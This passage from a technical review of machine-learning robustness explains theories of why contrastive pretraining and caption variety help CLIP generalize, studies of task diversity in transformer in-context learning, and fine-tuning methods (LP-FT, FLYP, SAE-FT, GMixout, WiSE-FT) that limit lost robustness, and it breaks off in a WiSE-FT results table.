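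To test this, Shen and colleagues estimated the link strengths on real images by training classifiers to tell two groups apart, such as clock photos and clock sketches, and using the error rate as the link strength. The condition held on both datasets. Across the 12 DomainNet pairs, a formula using only the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$ accounted for 78% of the variation in how well the contrastive model transferred, after an adjustment for how hard each target domain was. For the methods without contrastive pretraining, the same formula accounted for 21% on average. This is modest evidence because the formula has two fitted parameters and there are only 12 pairs, but Shen and colleagues also changed the pretraining data directly. Pretraining only on images that clearly belonged to one domain, which removes the images that bridge the two, lowered accuracy by 4 to 16 points compared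 with random subsets of the same size.

Adding unlabelled images from the other DomainNet domains to pretraining also raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 51.7%, but it increased the amount of data as well as its variety.

The random-link model is much more symmetrical than the links between real images. In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for general patterns of links, with a weaker condition. Images form clusters, such as sketches of dogs, and most links stay inside a cluster. The links that leave must go more often to the matching class, so that a dog photo has several times as many links to dog sketches as to cat sketches. The theorem does not depend on whether dog photos have more links to dog sketches or to cat photos. This matters because Shen and colleagues had found that transfer works both ways: a classifier that separates dogs from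 cats in photos also works on sketches, and one that separates photos from sketches of dogs also works on cats. A theory that required links across domains to be stronger than links across classes could explain only one of these.

The links between matching classes can be weak. If at most 1% of any image's links leave its cluster, the assumption can hold when only 0.08% lead to the matching class in the other domain, though the guaranteed accuracy improves as that share grows. HaoChen and colleagues also derived a new classifier from the proof. It averages the features of each class and emphasizes the directions in which features vary most. On two benchmarks where training and test images show different subtypes of the same broad classes, it scored 72.0% and 65.1%, against 54.7% and 46.4% for a linear probe on the same features.

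In both theories, the pretraining data include unlabelled images from the target domain. The proofs explain how a model can use drawings it has trained on without labels, which would help explain why a few million renditions in a web dataset were enough for most of CLIP's accuracy on renditions. They do not explain success on a style absent from pretraining, such as the gain on sketches that Kempf and colleagues got from clip art and paintings. The experiments also used models pretrained on the benchmark images, not on web-scale collections.

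### Why captions might add robustness

In these theories, models learn from image distortions. CLIP learns from captions, and Fang and colleagues had concluded that captions contribute almost nothing directly to its robustness. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They prove that in two situations a model trained on image-text pairs and used zero-shot is more robust than a supervised classifier trained on the same data, and they attribute the difference to the loss function and the captions.

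The proofs use linear networks and a simplified contrastive loss. In this setting, the similarity between an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is approximately

$$z^\top C\,z',$$

where $C$ records how strongly each image feature varies together with each text feature in the training data.

In the first situation, most cows in the training data stand on grass, which looks much the same in every image, while the cows differ in shape and colour. Each image has a cow feature $z_{\text{core}}$ that averages $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, with variance $\sigma^2$, and a grass feature $z_{\text{spu}}$ that agrees with the class with probability $p$ close to 1 but hardly varies otherwise. In the real world, grass is unrelated to the class. A supervised classifier relies on the grass feature because it varies less than the cow feature. Its accuracy is at most two-thirds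 in the real world and at most one-third, which is worse than guessing, on images where the grass feature disagrees with the class.

The contrastive model scores an image against the prompt for class $+1$ as roughly

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}} .$$

With $\sigma=1$, the cow feature has twice the weight of the grass feature. Accuracy is at least 81%, where the best possible is 85%, and it is 69% on images where the grass is misleading. The variance in cows makes them hard for a supervised classifier, but with the contrastive loss it raises the cow feature's weight. A supervised classifier gives every cow the same label, whereas the contrastive loss pushes each cow's image away from the captions of other cows, so the model has to encode what distinguishes one cow from another.

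The second situation is closer to the question of variety. Trees in pictures labelled "tree" have green leaves, but a bare tree may stand in the background of a picture of a wolf. A supervised classifier has no use for the bare tree because it doesn't help to identify wolves. A contrastive model learns from it if the caption mentions it, and so learns that trees need not be green. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the misleading feature, $\beta$ the strength with which features appear in other classes' pictures, and $2m$ the number of classes. The contrastive model reaches 100% accuracy if

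$$\beta^2 m>\frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2 .$$

With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, a supervised classifier reaches at most 60% accuracy. The contrastive model needs $m>1{,}792$, or more than 3,584 classes, and below that number its accuracy is at most 50%. In this theoretical setting, the benefit of the contrastive loss depends on training data with very many classes whose images also show objects from other classes.

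Captions must also be informative. In the cow example, robustness rises with how often captions describe the individual cow, and descriptions of the grass make no difference. In the tree example, each feature other than the main subject must appear in captions often enough. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and 20,000 classes, the required frequency is about 18%. If captions only name the class, the advantage over supervised training disappears. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that template captions added no robustness. Their Flickr captions may have had too little detail to test the theory properly.

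In small experiments, Xue and colleagues trained three-layer networks on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using two captioned datasets, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models had more effective robustness than supervised ones but were less accurate on the standard test, so the accuracies under shift were similar. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced robustness. In a separate experiment that trained the encoders from scratch, removing the comparison between images and captions of the same class also reduced robustness.

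The proofs also give the zero-shot classifier an advantage that real training does not guarantee. They represent the prompt for "cow" by the average cow in the real world, where grass is unrelated to cows, so the prompt carries none of the training data's bias. A supervised classifier gets no such information. In practice, a model learns what prompts mean from the same biased captions that it learns images from.

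This is still the best theoretical case that the training objective matters. It doesn't contradict the logistic-regression argument, because Xue and colleagues say fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features brings back the weakness of supervised learning. Evidence from large models is less favourable. DINOv3, which was trained without captions, nearly matched the best text-trained models on the ImageNet shifts, but its scores came from classifiers fitted to ImageNet, so they did not test the zero-shot advantage the theory describes.

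### How variety can favour a general rule

A third body of work studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers usually test in-context learning, where a model learns a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. They generate the pretraining data, so they can set exactly how varied its tasks or sequences are.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) proves that a small transformer switches from a shortcut to a general rule as its training sequences become more varied. Each sequence has $\ell$ random symbols, a trigger symbol, an output symbol, $\ell$ more random symbols, and then the trigger again. The model must predict the output symbol. The general rule, called an induction head, is to find the earlier trigger and copy the symbol after it. But because both random stretches have length $\ell$, the output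 is always in the middle of the sequence, so the model can copy the middle symbol without finding the trigger. This shortcut fails on test sequences where the two stretches differ in length.

The measure of variety is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$. If all gaps are the same, $R=1$. If they are spread evenly from 10 to 19, $R$ is about 0.14, and from 10 to 109 it is about 0.04. Kawata and colleagues proved that the model learns the general rule when $R$ falls below a threshold and fails on some sequences with unequal gaps when $R$ is above a second threshold. Both are proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of different trigger symbols.

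Each training sequence strengthens the link between a trigger and its earlier occurrence whatever the gap between them, but it strengthens the shortcut only for its own gap length. Varying the gaps therefore slows learning of the shortcut, because each gap length appears in fewer sequences. Having many different triggers slows learning of the general rule in the same way, so more triggers require more varied gaps. The shortcut stays 100% accurate on the training data however much the gaps vary.

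Longer gaps lower $R$ but take more computation per sequence, and Kawata and colleagues derive the mixture of gaps that lets the network learn the general rule with the least computation. More training sequences are also needed. When gaps are spread evenly over $K$ lengths, the number needed to learn the attention weights grows in proportion to $K$. The proofs cover a one-layer network trained with a single large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices, with the previous symbol already included in the input at every position. The researchers report evidence of a similar switch under ordinary training.

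Thresholds also appear in a regression task. The model sees a list of pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, where $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ plus noise, and must predict $y$ for a new $x$. Each vector $w$ is a separate task. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) held the total number of training sequences fixed and varied the number of distinct tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the model did well on those tasks but could not solve new ones. Above roughly 2,900 tasks, small transformers learned much as they did with an unlimited supply. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analyses the same transition in a simplified transformer and measures variety by the number of tasks relative to the number of dimensions of $x$.

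The new tasks in the 2023 experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead drew each training task's $w$ from a cap on a ten-dimensional sphere, containing all directions within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed one, and tested on the whole sphere. They trained 12 ten-layer transformers, with $\phi$ from 15° to 180°. Models trained with $\phi$ below about 120° did well inside the cap and poorly outside it, while those trained with a larger $\phi$ did about equally well everywhere. With noisy data, the transition moved to about 135°.

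In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to 90° from any given point. By the formula for the area of a cap, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. Models therefore generalized fully only when training covered nearly the whole sphere, so only the most distant tasks were new. Partial generalization needed much less coverage. Models trained on 45° caps, which cover under 1% of the sphere, did better on the most distant tasks than the best strategy that assumes every task lies in the cap.

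With few examples in the input, specialized models beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks inside the cap. Models trained on wide caps lacked this advantage and performed about as well as least squares. Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models with different combinations of cap angle and number of tasks. Models trained on too few tasks generalized neither inside nor outside the cap, and models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalized only inside it.

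### When more variety does not help

The advantage of specialization suggests that variety involves a trade-off. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) varied how often extreme tasks occur in pretraining. Extreme tasks are rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but much more common than under a bell curve. Their theory predicts that heavy tails help a model identify which task it faces when the test tasks shift, because it does not treat unusual tasks as nearly impossible. But heavy tails hurt generalization when there are few training tasks, because a small sample can be unrepresentative. Their experiments on simulated random processes supported both predictions.

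Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the exact test error of a simplified transformer on the regression task in the limit of many dimensions. The training tasks vary more along some directions than others, and the test tasks may vary differently. Part of the error depends on the mismatch. A simple measure that conveys the idea is

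$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right),$$

where the matrices $C$ describe how much tasks vary along each of $d$ directions. Suppose there are two directions, with training variances 1.5 and 0.5. If the test tasks have variance 2 along the first and none along the second, the measure is 0.67. If all their variance is along the second, it is 2. The formula that Letey and colleagues derived is more complicated, since it also accounts for the limited number of training tasks, and it predicted the performance of ordinary transformers trained on the same problem.

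When the test tasks match the training tasks, the error falls steadily as the number of distinct training tasks grows, but more tasks can raise the error when the test tasks lie along directions that were weak in training. The number of tasks is therefore a different kind of variety from the angle in the experiments by Goddard and colleagues, because drawing more tasks from an uneven distribution teaches the model that distribution more precisely, including its weak directions. Letey and colleagues also found that pretraining on exactly the distribution of the test tasks is not always best.

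All the transformer results come from synthetic tasks, where researchers can count the tasks or measure the angle between them. No such measure exists for ordinary text and images, so nobody can yet say whether a large model's training data are above a threshold. In the nearest comparison from image models, Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportions of two web sources in CLIP's training data, and its robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. That doesn't rule out thresholds, since a model may learn thousands of separate rules that switch at different points, which would make average accuracy change gradually.

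## Why does fine-tuning reduce robustness, and how can training limit the loss?

Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled images for a task makes it better at that task but usually less robust. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, before and after end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of the five shifts (%) |
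|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 80.7 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 35.2 | 52.8 |

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 12.4 points but lowered its average accuracy under distribution shift by 5.6 points. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose, but by less than expected from the ImageNet gain. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ordinary ImageNet models predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 55.6% before fine-tuning and 69.4% after. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the amount by which its accuracy exceeds this prediction, therefore fell from 6.3 points to 1.0.

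Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features of a larger CLIP model, and it lost less than five points on each of these tests. The losses here were 13.6 points on ImageNet-R and 14.9 on ImageNet-A. This suggests that fitting a new classifier causes some of the loss and that changing the features causes more.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The main models were image classifiers pretrained on JFT, Google's very large internal set of labelled images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models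 trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

In these experiments, accuracy on the shifted tests kept rising along with ImageNet accuracy, but more slowly than the trend line for ordinary models, until the pretrained models were back on the line. Larger networks peaked higher above the line, and so did models pretrained on larger and more varied data. Of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model got wrong, the best model at its peak got about 10% right, so it was not just a less accurate version of an ordinary model.

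Forgetting what the model learned in pretraining doesn't seem to explain why fine-tuning reduces robustness. Andreassen and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, it kept 63% accuracy but no more effective robustness than with CIFAR-10 alone. Reusing the pretrained model's own classes as labels for the new task didn't help either. Fine-tuning on the hardest examples raised effective robustness but lowered the final accuracy.

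### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism for the loss of robustness in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their explanation starts from the usual way of fine-tuning, which puts a new, randomly initialized linear classifier, called the head, on top of the pretrained network and trains both together.

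They analyse a network with two linear layers, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$. The matrix $B$ turns an input with $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the head $v$ turns the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies a good $B$, while $v$ starts out random. If the prediction for a training example $(x,y)$ is off by $e=v^\top Bx-y$, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\nabla_B = 2e\,v\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_v = 2e\,Bx .$$

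The damage happens in three steps.

1. The random head makes large errors, so $e$ is large and sends large gradients into the features as well as the head.
2. The gradient for $B$ is a multiple of $x^\top$. The features therefore change for inputs along directions in the training data, and stay the same for inputs perpendicular to all of them.
3. The head and the changed features adapt to each other until the training error is zero. The head is then wrong for inputs whose features did not change.

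The second step uses the same fact about gradients as the logistic-regression argument of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. The unchanged weights can preserve something useful in a one-layer model, but in a two-layer model the head changes for every input, so the unchanged features no longer fit it.

For example, suppose an input has two numbers, the strength of the evidence for "tortoise" in a photograph and in a sketch, and pretraining has produced a feature that adds them, $B=(1,1)$. The correct output is four times this feature. The head starts at $v=1$, and the fine-tuning data contain only photographs, with $x=(1,0)$ and $y=4$. The head and the photograph weight start equal and get equal gradients, so with small steps they rise together until both are 2 and their product is 4.

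| Method | Feature weights $B$ | Head $v$ | Output for a photograph (correct: 4) | Output for a sketch (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | (2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Fine-tuning fits the photographs perfectly but gets the sketch wrong. In the last row, the head is already correct when fine-tuning begins, so the error and both gradients are zero, and the features do not change.

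For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error under shift at every time $t$ during fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}(t)}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\!\left(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\right)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\varepsilon\right).$$

Here $w_\star$ is the true weight vector, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features. The number $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the shifted inputs' second-moment matrix, which is positive if those inputs vary in every direction. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions absent from the training data. The head's initial error is $\varphi^2=|(v_0\cdot v_\star)^2-(v_\star\cdot v_\star)^2|$, where $v_0$ is the starting head and $v_\star$ the correct one.

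Early stopping cannot remove the problem because the bound holds at every $t$. The bound shrinks as the starting head gets closer to the correct one. When the pretrained features are poor, $\varepsilon$ is large and the bound falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, as the features approach perfection, the linear probe's error under shift becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On ordinary test data, fine-tuning has lower error because it can correct imperfect features and a linear probe cannot.

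### Training the head first

The bound suggests limiting the loss by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT. They compared it with linear probing alone and fine-tuning alone on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP for the four ImageNet tests and several kinds of pretrained ResNet-50 for the rest.

| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
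|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, all except ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely replicate the original test sets. The gap was widest for models trained on DomainNet's sketches and tested on its photographs, clip art and paintings. There, fine-tuning scored 55.5%, the linear probe 79.7% and LP-FT 80.7%.

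Several checks supported the theory. The researchers tried choosing the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, which a developer could not normally do, but this raised fine-tuning's accuracy to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe. With a weaker pretrained model and a test on unfamiliar kinds of animal, fine-tuning beat the linear probe under shift by 71% to 66%, as expected if probing's advantage depends on good features. LP-FT also changed the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

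The evidence that fine-tuning distorts features is weaker. The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of ID images more than those of OOD images. It did, but only by about 13%, with average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167. The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion also covers only perfect pretrained features, for which linear probing alone would be enough.

### What distortion leaves unexplained

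A linear probe leaves the features frozen, so it can't distort them, but it is also less robust than zero-shot CLIP. Kumar and colleagues' probe on CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 58.1% on the four ImageNet shifts, while the zero-shot model averages 59.5% in the table above, excluding ObjectNet, even though the probe was 11 points better on ImageNet itself. Andreassen and colleagues likewise found that effective robustness disappeared whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer.

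In the two-layer theory, the probe does well under shift because the training data are enough to identify the correct head. Real training data also contain spurious features, so a head trained on photographs of tortoises on land can give weight to the land. Xue and colleagues attribute this weakness to supervised classifiers, and it occurs even when the pretrained features are perfect.

The starting head affects how robust the fine-tuned model is. In *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same CLIP model from three heads. ImageNet accuracy was between 81.0% and 81.7% for all three, but average accuracy under shift was 45.1% from a random head, 48.7% from the zero-shot head that CLIP builds out of class names, and 54.0% from a linear probe. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 53.5%. (Their ObjectNet scores are far lower than other researchers', so these averages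 are comparable only with each other.) The zero-shot head already classifies 68% of ImageNet correctly, but fine-tuning from it lowered average accuracy under shift by almost five points, so a bad starting head is not the only cause of the loss.

LP-FT has also done worse in later comparisons. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet's sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. LP-FT scored 61.2%, ordinary fine-tuning 62.4% and a linear probe 64.4%. Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT beat fine-tuning by 25 points on the same shift, using a smaller version of DomainNet with about 20,000 training images.

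*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking of probing and fine-tuning. Across seven fine-tuning strategies and six training domains, linear probing had the lowest accuracy under shift (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%), with the other strategies close together. This is consistent with the theory if the pretrained features were weak or the domains were close, but it means that freezing the features is not safe general advice.

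### Methods that hold the model near its start

Most other remedies accept that the whole network will change and try to limit how much. They usually add a penalty to the training loss,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,D(\text{fine-tuned model},\ \text{pretrained model}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $D$ measures how far the model has moved. The methods differ in what they compare.

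L2-SP, from *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018), penalizes the squared distance between the current and pretrained parameters, $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls parameters towards zero, and so away from their pretrained values. L2-SP helped even with early stopping, but the experiments measured accuracy on the new task, not robustness. Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT did better than this kind of penalty on one of the distribution shifts they tested. A drawback of the penalty is that equal changes to two parameters can have very different effects on the network's behaviour.

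Some methods freeze all the pretrained weights and train small added modules called adapters. On a smaller CLIP model, Kim and colleagues tested two existing adapter methods, which averaged 48.5% and 48.3% accuracy under shift. Full fine-tuning averaged 44.2% and zero-shot CLIP 48.7%, so freezing the weights prevented most of the loss but did not improve on zero-shot CLIP.

**Features.** MIRO, introduced in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022), is based on the idea of an "oracle" model whose features work in every domain. Ideally, training would keep the mutual information between the model's features and the oracle's high, meaning that each reveals as much as possible about the other. No such oracle exists, so MIRO uses the pretrained model instead. The features can therefore change form as long as they keep the information in the pretrained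 features.

Mao and colleagues' method, CAR-FT, preserves CLIP's ability to recognise the context of a picture, such as its style or viewpoint. Before fine-tuning, CLIP correctly sorted 82.5% of the images in PACS into photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches by comparing them with text prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on the object classes, it sorted only 26.7% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

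CAR-FT uses prompts that name contexts instead of objects to turn each training image into a probability distribution over contexts. It does this with both the original and the fine-tuned network and adds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_{c} p_0(c\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(c\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)} .$$

Here $p_0$ comes from the original network, $p$ from the fine-tuned one, and $\alpha=1$. If the original network gave a picture probabilities of 0.9 for "photo" and 0.1 for "painting", and the fine-tuned one gave 0.5 for each, the penalty would be $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$. With this penalty, ImageNet accuracy was 83.3% and average accuracy under shift was 56.9%, the latter 8.2 points higher than when fine-tuning from the same zero-shot head without the penalty.

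*CLIPood* (2023) keeps CLIP's method of comparing each image with the text vectors of the class names instead of training a new head. It also adds an adaptive margin to the loss, based on how the classes relate in the text space, so that training preserves how close they are in meaning. On DomainNet, this margin improved results by up to 1.2 points. CLIPood also averages the model's weights over the course of training.

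*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same contrastive loss used in pretraining and adds no penalty. FLYP turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a tortoise", and updates the image and text networks together. Averaged over seven shifts, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.2 points under shift and 1.8 points on ordinary test data.

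Nobody knows exactly why FLYP works. Goyal and colleagues got worse results when they trained both networks on the same captions with the usual classification loss, so neither the captions nor the extra training of the text network can account for the gain. The contrastive loss also appears flawed here, because when two images in a batch belong to the same class, it treats each one's caption as wrong for the other. A batch of 512 images from 1,000 classes contains about 130 such pairs. Correcting this lowered accuracy.

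### Limiting how far the features move

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how much fine-tuning changes CLIP's features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image's vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many entries correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a ladder or red paint. They trained the autoencoder on the original CLIP model and applied it to fine-tuned versions. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the dictionary entries active in the original model were still active.

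Their method, SAE-FT, freezes the autoencoder and penalizes two kinds of change. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's vector, $W_d$ the dictionary, $s^0$ and $s$ the strengths of its $p$ entries before and after fine-tuning, and $\Delta s=s-s^0$. The penalty is

$$\lambda_1\lVert \Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0}|s_k| .$$

The first term penalizes changes that the dictionary cannot express, and the second penalizes activating entries that were inactive for that image in the original model. The second term does not penalize strengthening or weakening entries that were already active. In one example, zero-shot CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the schooner entry was still active, but the pirate ship entry had become the stronger of the two.

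The next table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Morelli and colleagues ran SAE-FT and the plain feature penalty themselves, and took the figures for the other fine-tuning methods from earlier work.

| Method | What it holds on to | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Average of the four shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
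| Zero-shot | Everything | 68.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | 81.3 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 49.1 | 71.7 | 59.1 |
| FLYP | Training objective | 82.6 | 71.4 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 72.7 | 60.6 |
| CAR-FT | Context predictions | 81.9 | 75.6 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 72.8 | 62.5 |
| Feature penalty, $\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$ | Features | 82.8 | 78.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 73.9 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | Features, by concept | 82.9 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

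The plain penalty, which only limits the size of the change, averaged within 0.1 points of SAE-FT. Morelli and colleagues call the difference marginal and say SAE-FT's main advantage is that it makes the changes interpretable. The plain penalty also beat CAR-FT, even though it uses no information about contexts. In Mao and colleagues' own tests, CAR-FT averaged 63.0% on these four shifts, still below the plain penalty. Losing context recognition may therefore be a symptom of the features changing too much, rather than the specific cause of the lost robustness. Averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models, a method called WiSE-FT, reached 64.4%.

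A method's apparent gain depends heavily on the fine-tuning baseline it is compared with. Ordinary fine-tuning averages 59.1% in this table but 53.7% on the same four tests in Kim and colleagues' figures, so SAE-FT's advantage is 5.5 points over the first baseline and 10.9 over the second.

### When the starting point is worth keeping

Keeping a model close to its pretrained starting point makes sense only if that starting point is good. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared many methods on two tasks, DomainNet and the wildlife-camera task iWildCam. Without fine-tuning, CLIP does well on DomainNet but scores very low on iWildCam. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms and counts every species equally.

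| Method | DomainNet, untrained domains (accuracy, %) | iWildCam, same cameras (macro F1) | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| Linear probe | 62.4 | 31.6 | 24.7 |
| LP-FT | 60.0 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| CLIPood | 61.6 | 41.6 | 24.7 |
| FLYP | 63.7 | 42.5 | 30.4 |
| Mixout | 67.3 | 43.5 | 32.9 |
| PACE | 71.5 | 43.1 | 32.3 |
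| GMixout | 72.6 | 51.8 | 38.4 |

In a preliminary comparison of models trained on DomainNet's sketches, none of the robust fine-tuning methods tested beat zero-shot CLIP under shift. In the fuller comparison, four methods averaged above zero-shot CLIP, but the best earlier one, PACE, led it by only 1.4 points. PACE trains a small number of added parameters to keep features consistent under random noise. On iWildCam's new cameras, PACE and every other earlier method in the table did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues' plain feature penalty also did worse on new cameras, scoring 34.7 against 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

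GMixout, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' method, is designed to do well on both kinds of task by moving the reference point. It builds on Mixout, which resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values at each training step. GMixout keeps the same random selection for many steps and trains only about 10% of the weights during that time. It then moves the reference halfway towards the newly trained weights and draws another selection. Each selection trains a different part of the network, so the final model works somewhat like an average of many models from a single training run, an effect the researchers call implicit ensembling. Moving the reference and training only some of the weights at a time both mattered. On DomainNet's sketches, GMixout scored 75.3%, against 68.3% for a version that moved the reference in the same way but trained all the weights at once.

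GMixout's gains were smaller on ImageNet. It averaged 60.7% accuracy on the four shifts, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 59.1% for zero-shot CLIP in the same study. Its accuracy on ImageNet itself was about one percentage point lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Even the best of these methods lose some of CLIP's effective robustness on some tests. SAE-FT scored 73.9% on ImageNetV2, where ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy are predicted to score 71.8%, so it kept about 2 of the original 6 points of effective robustness. It did preserve accuracy on the harder shifts. SAE-FT gained 14.6 points on ImageNet while staying slightly ahead of zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the two tests on which ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage.

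## How do weight averaging and ensembling preserve robustness?

The training methods in the previous section constrain the model while it learns the new task. A less demanding approach is to combine the model with others after ordinary fine-tuning. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several models into one. Output ensembling keeps the models separate, runs each on every image and averages their predictions.

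### Mixing the zero-shot and fine-tuned models

WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), from Wortsman and colleagues, mixes zero-shot CLIP, with parameters $\theta_0$, and the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, with parameters $\theta_1$:

$$\theta(a)=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_1 .$$

At $a=0$ the mixture is the zero-shot model, at $a=1$ it is the fine-tuned model, and at $a=0.5$ every parameter is halfway between its values in the two. The parameters include the classifier, which in the zero-shot model consists of the text vectors of the class names. Mixing needs no further training, and the mixture takes no more compute to run than either original.

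The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned end to end on ImageNet. The effective robustness figures are calculated from the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ordinary ImageNet models.

| $a$ | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of the five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
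| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 6.3 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 5.0 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 3.7 | 80.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 63.0 |
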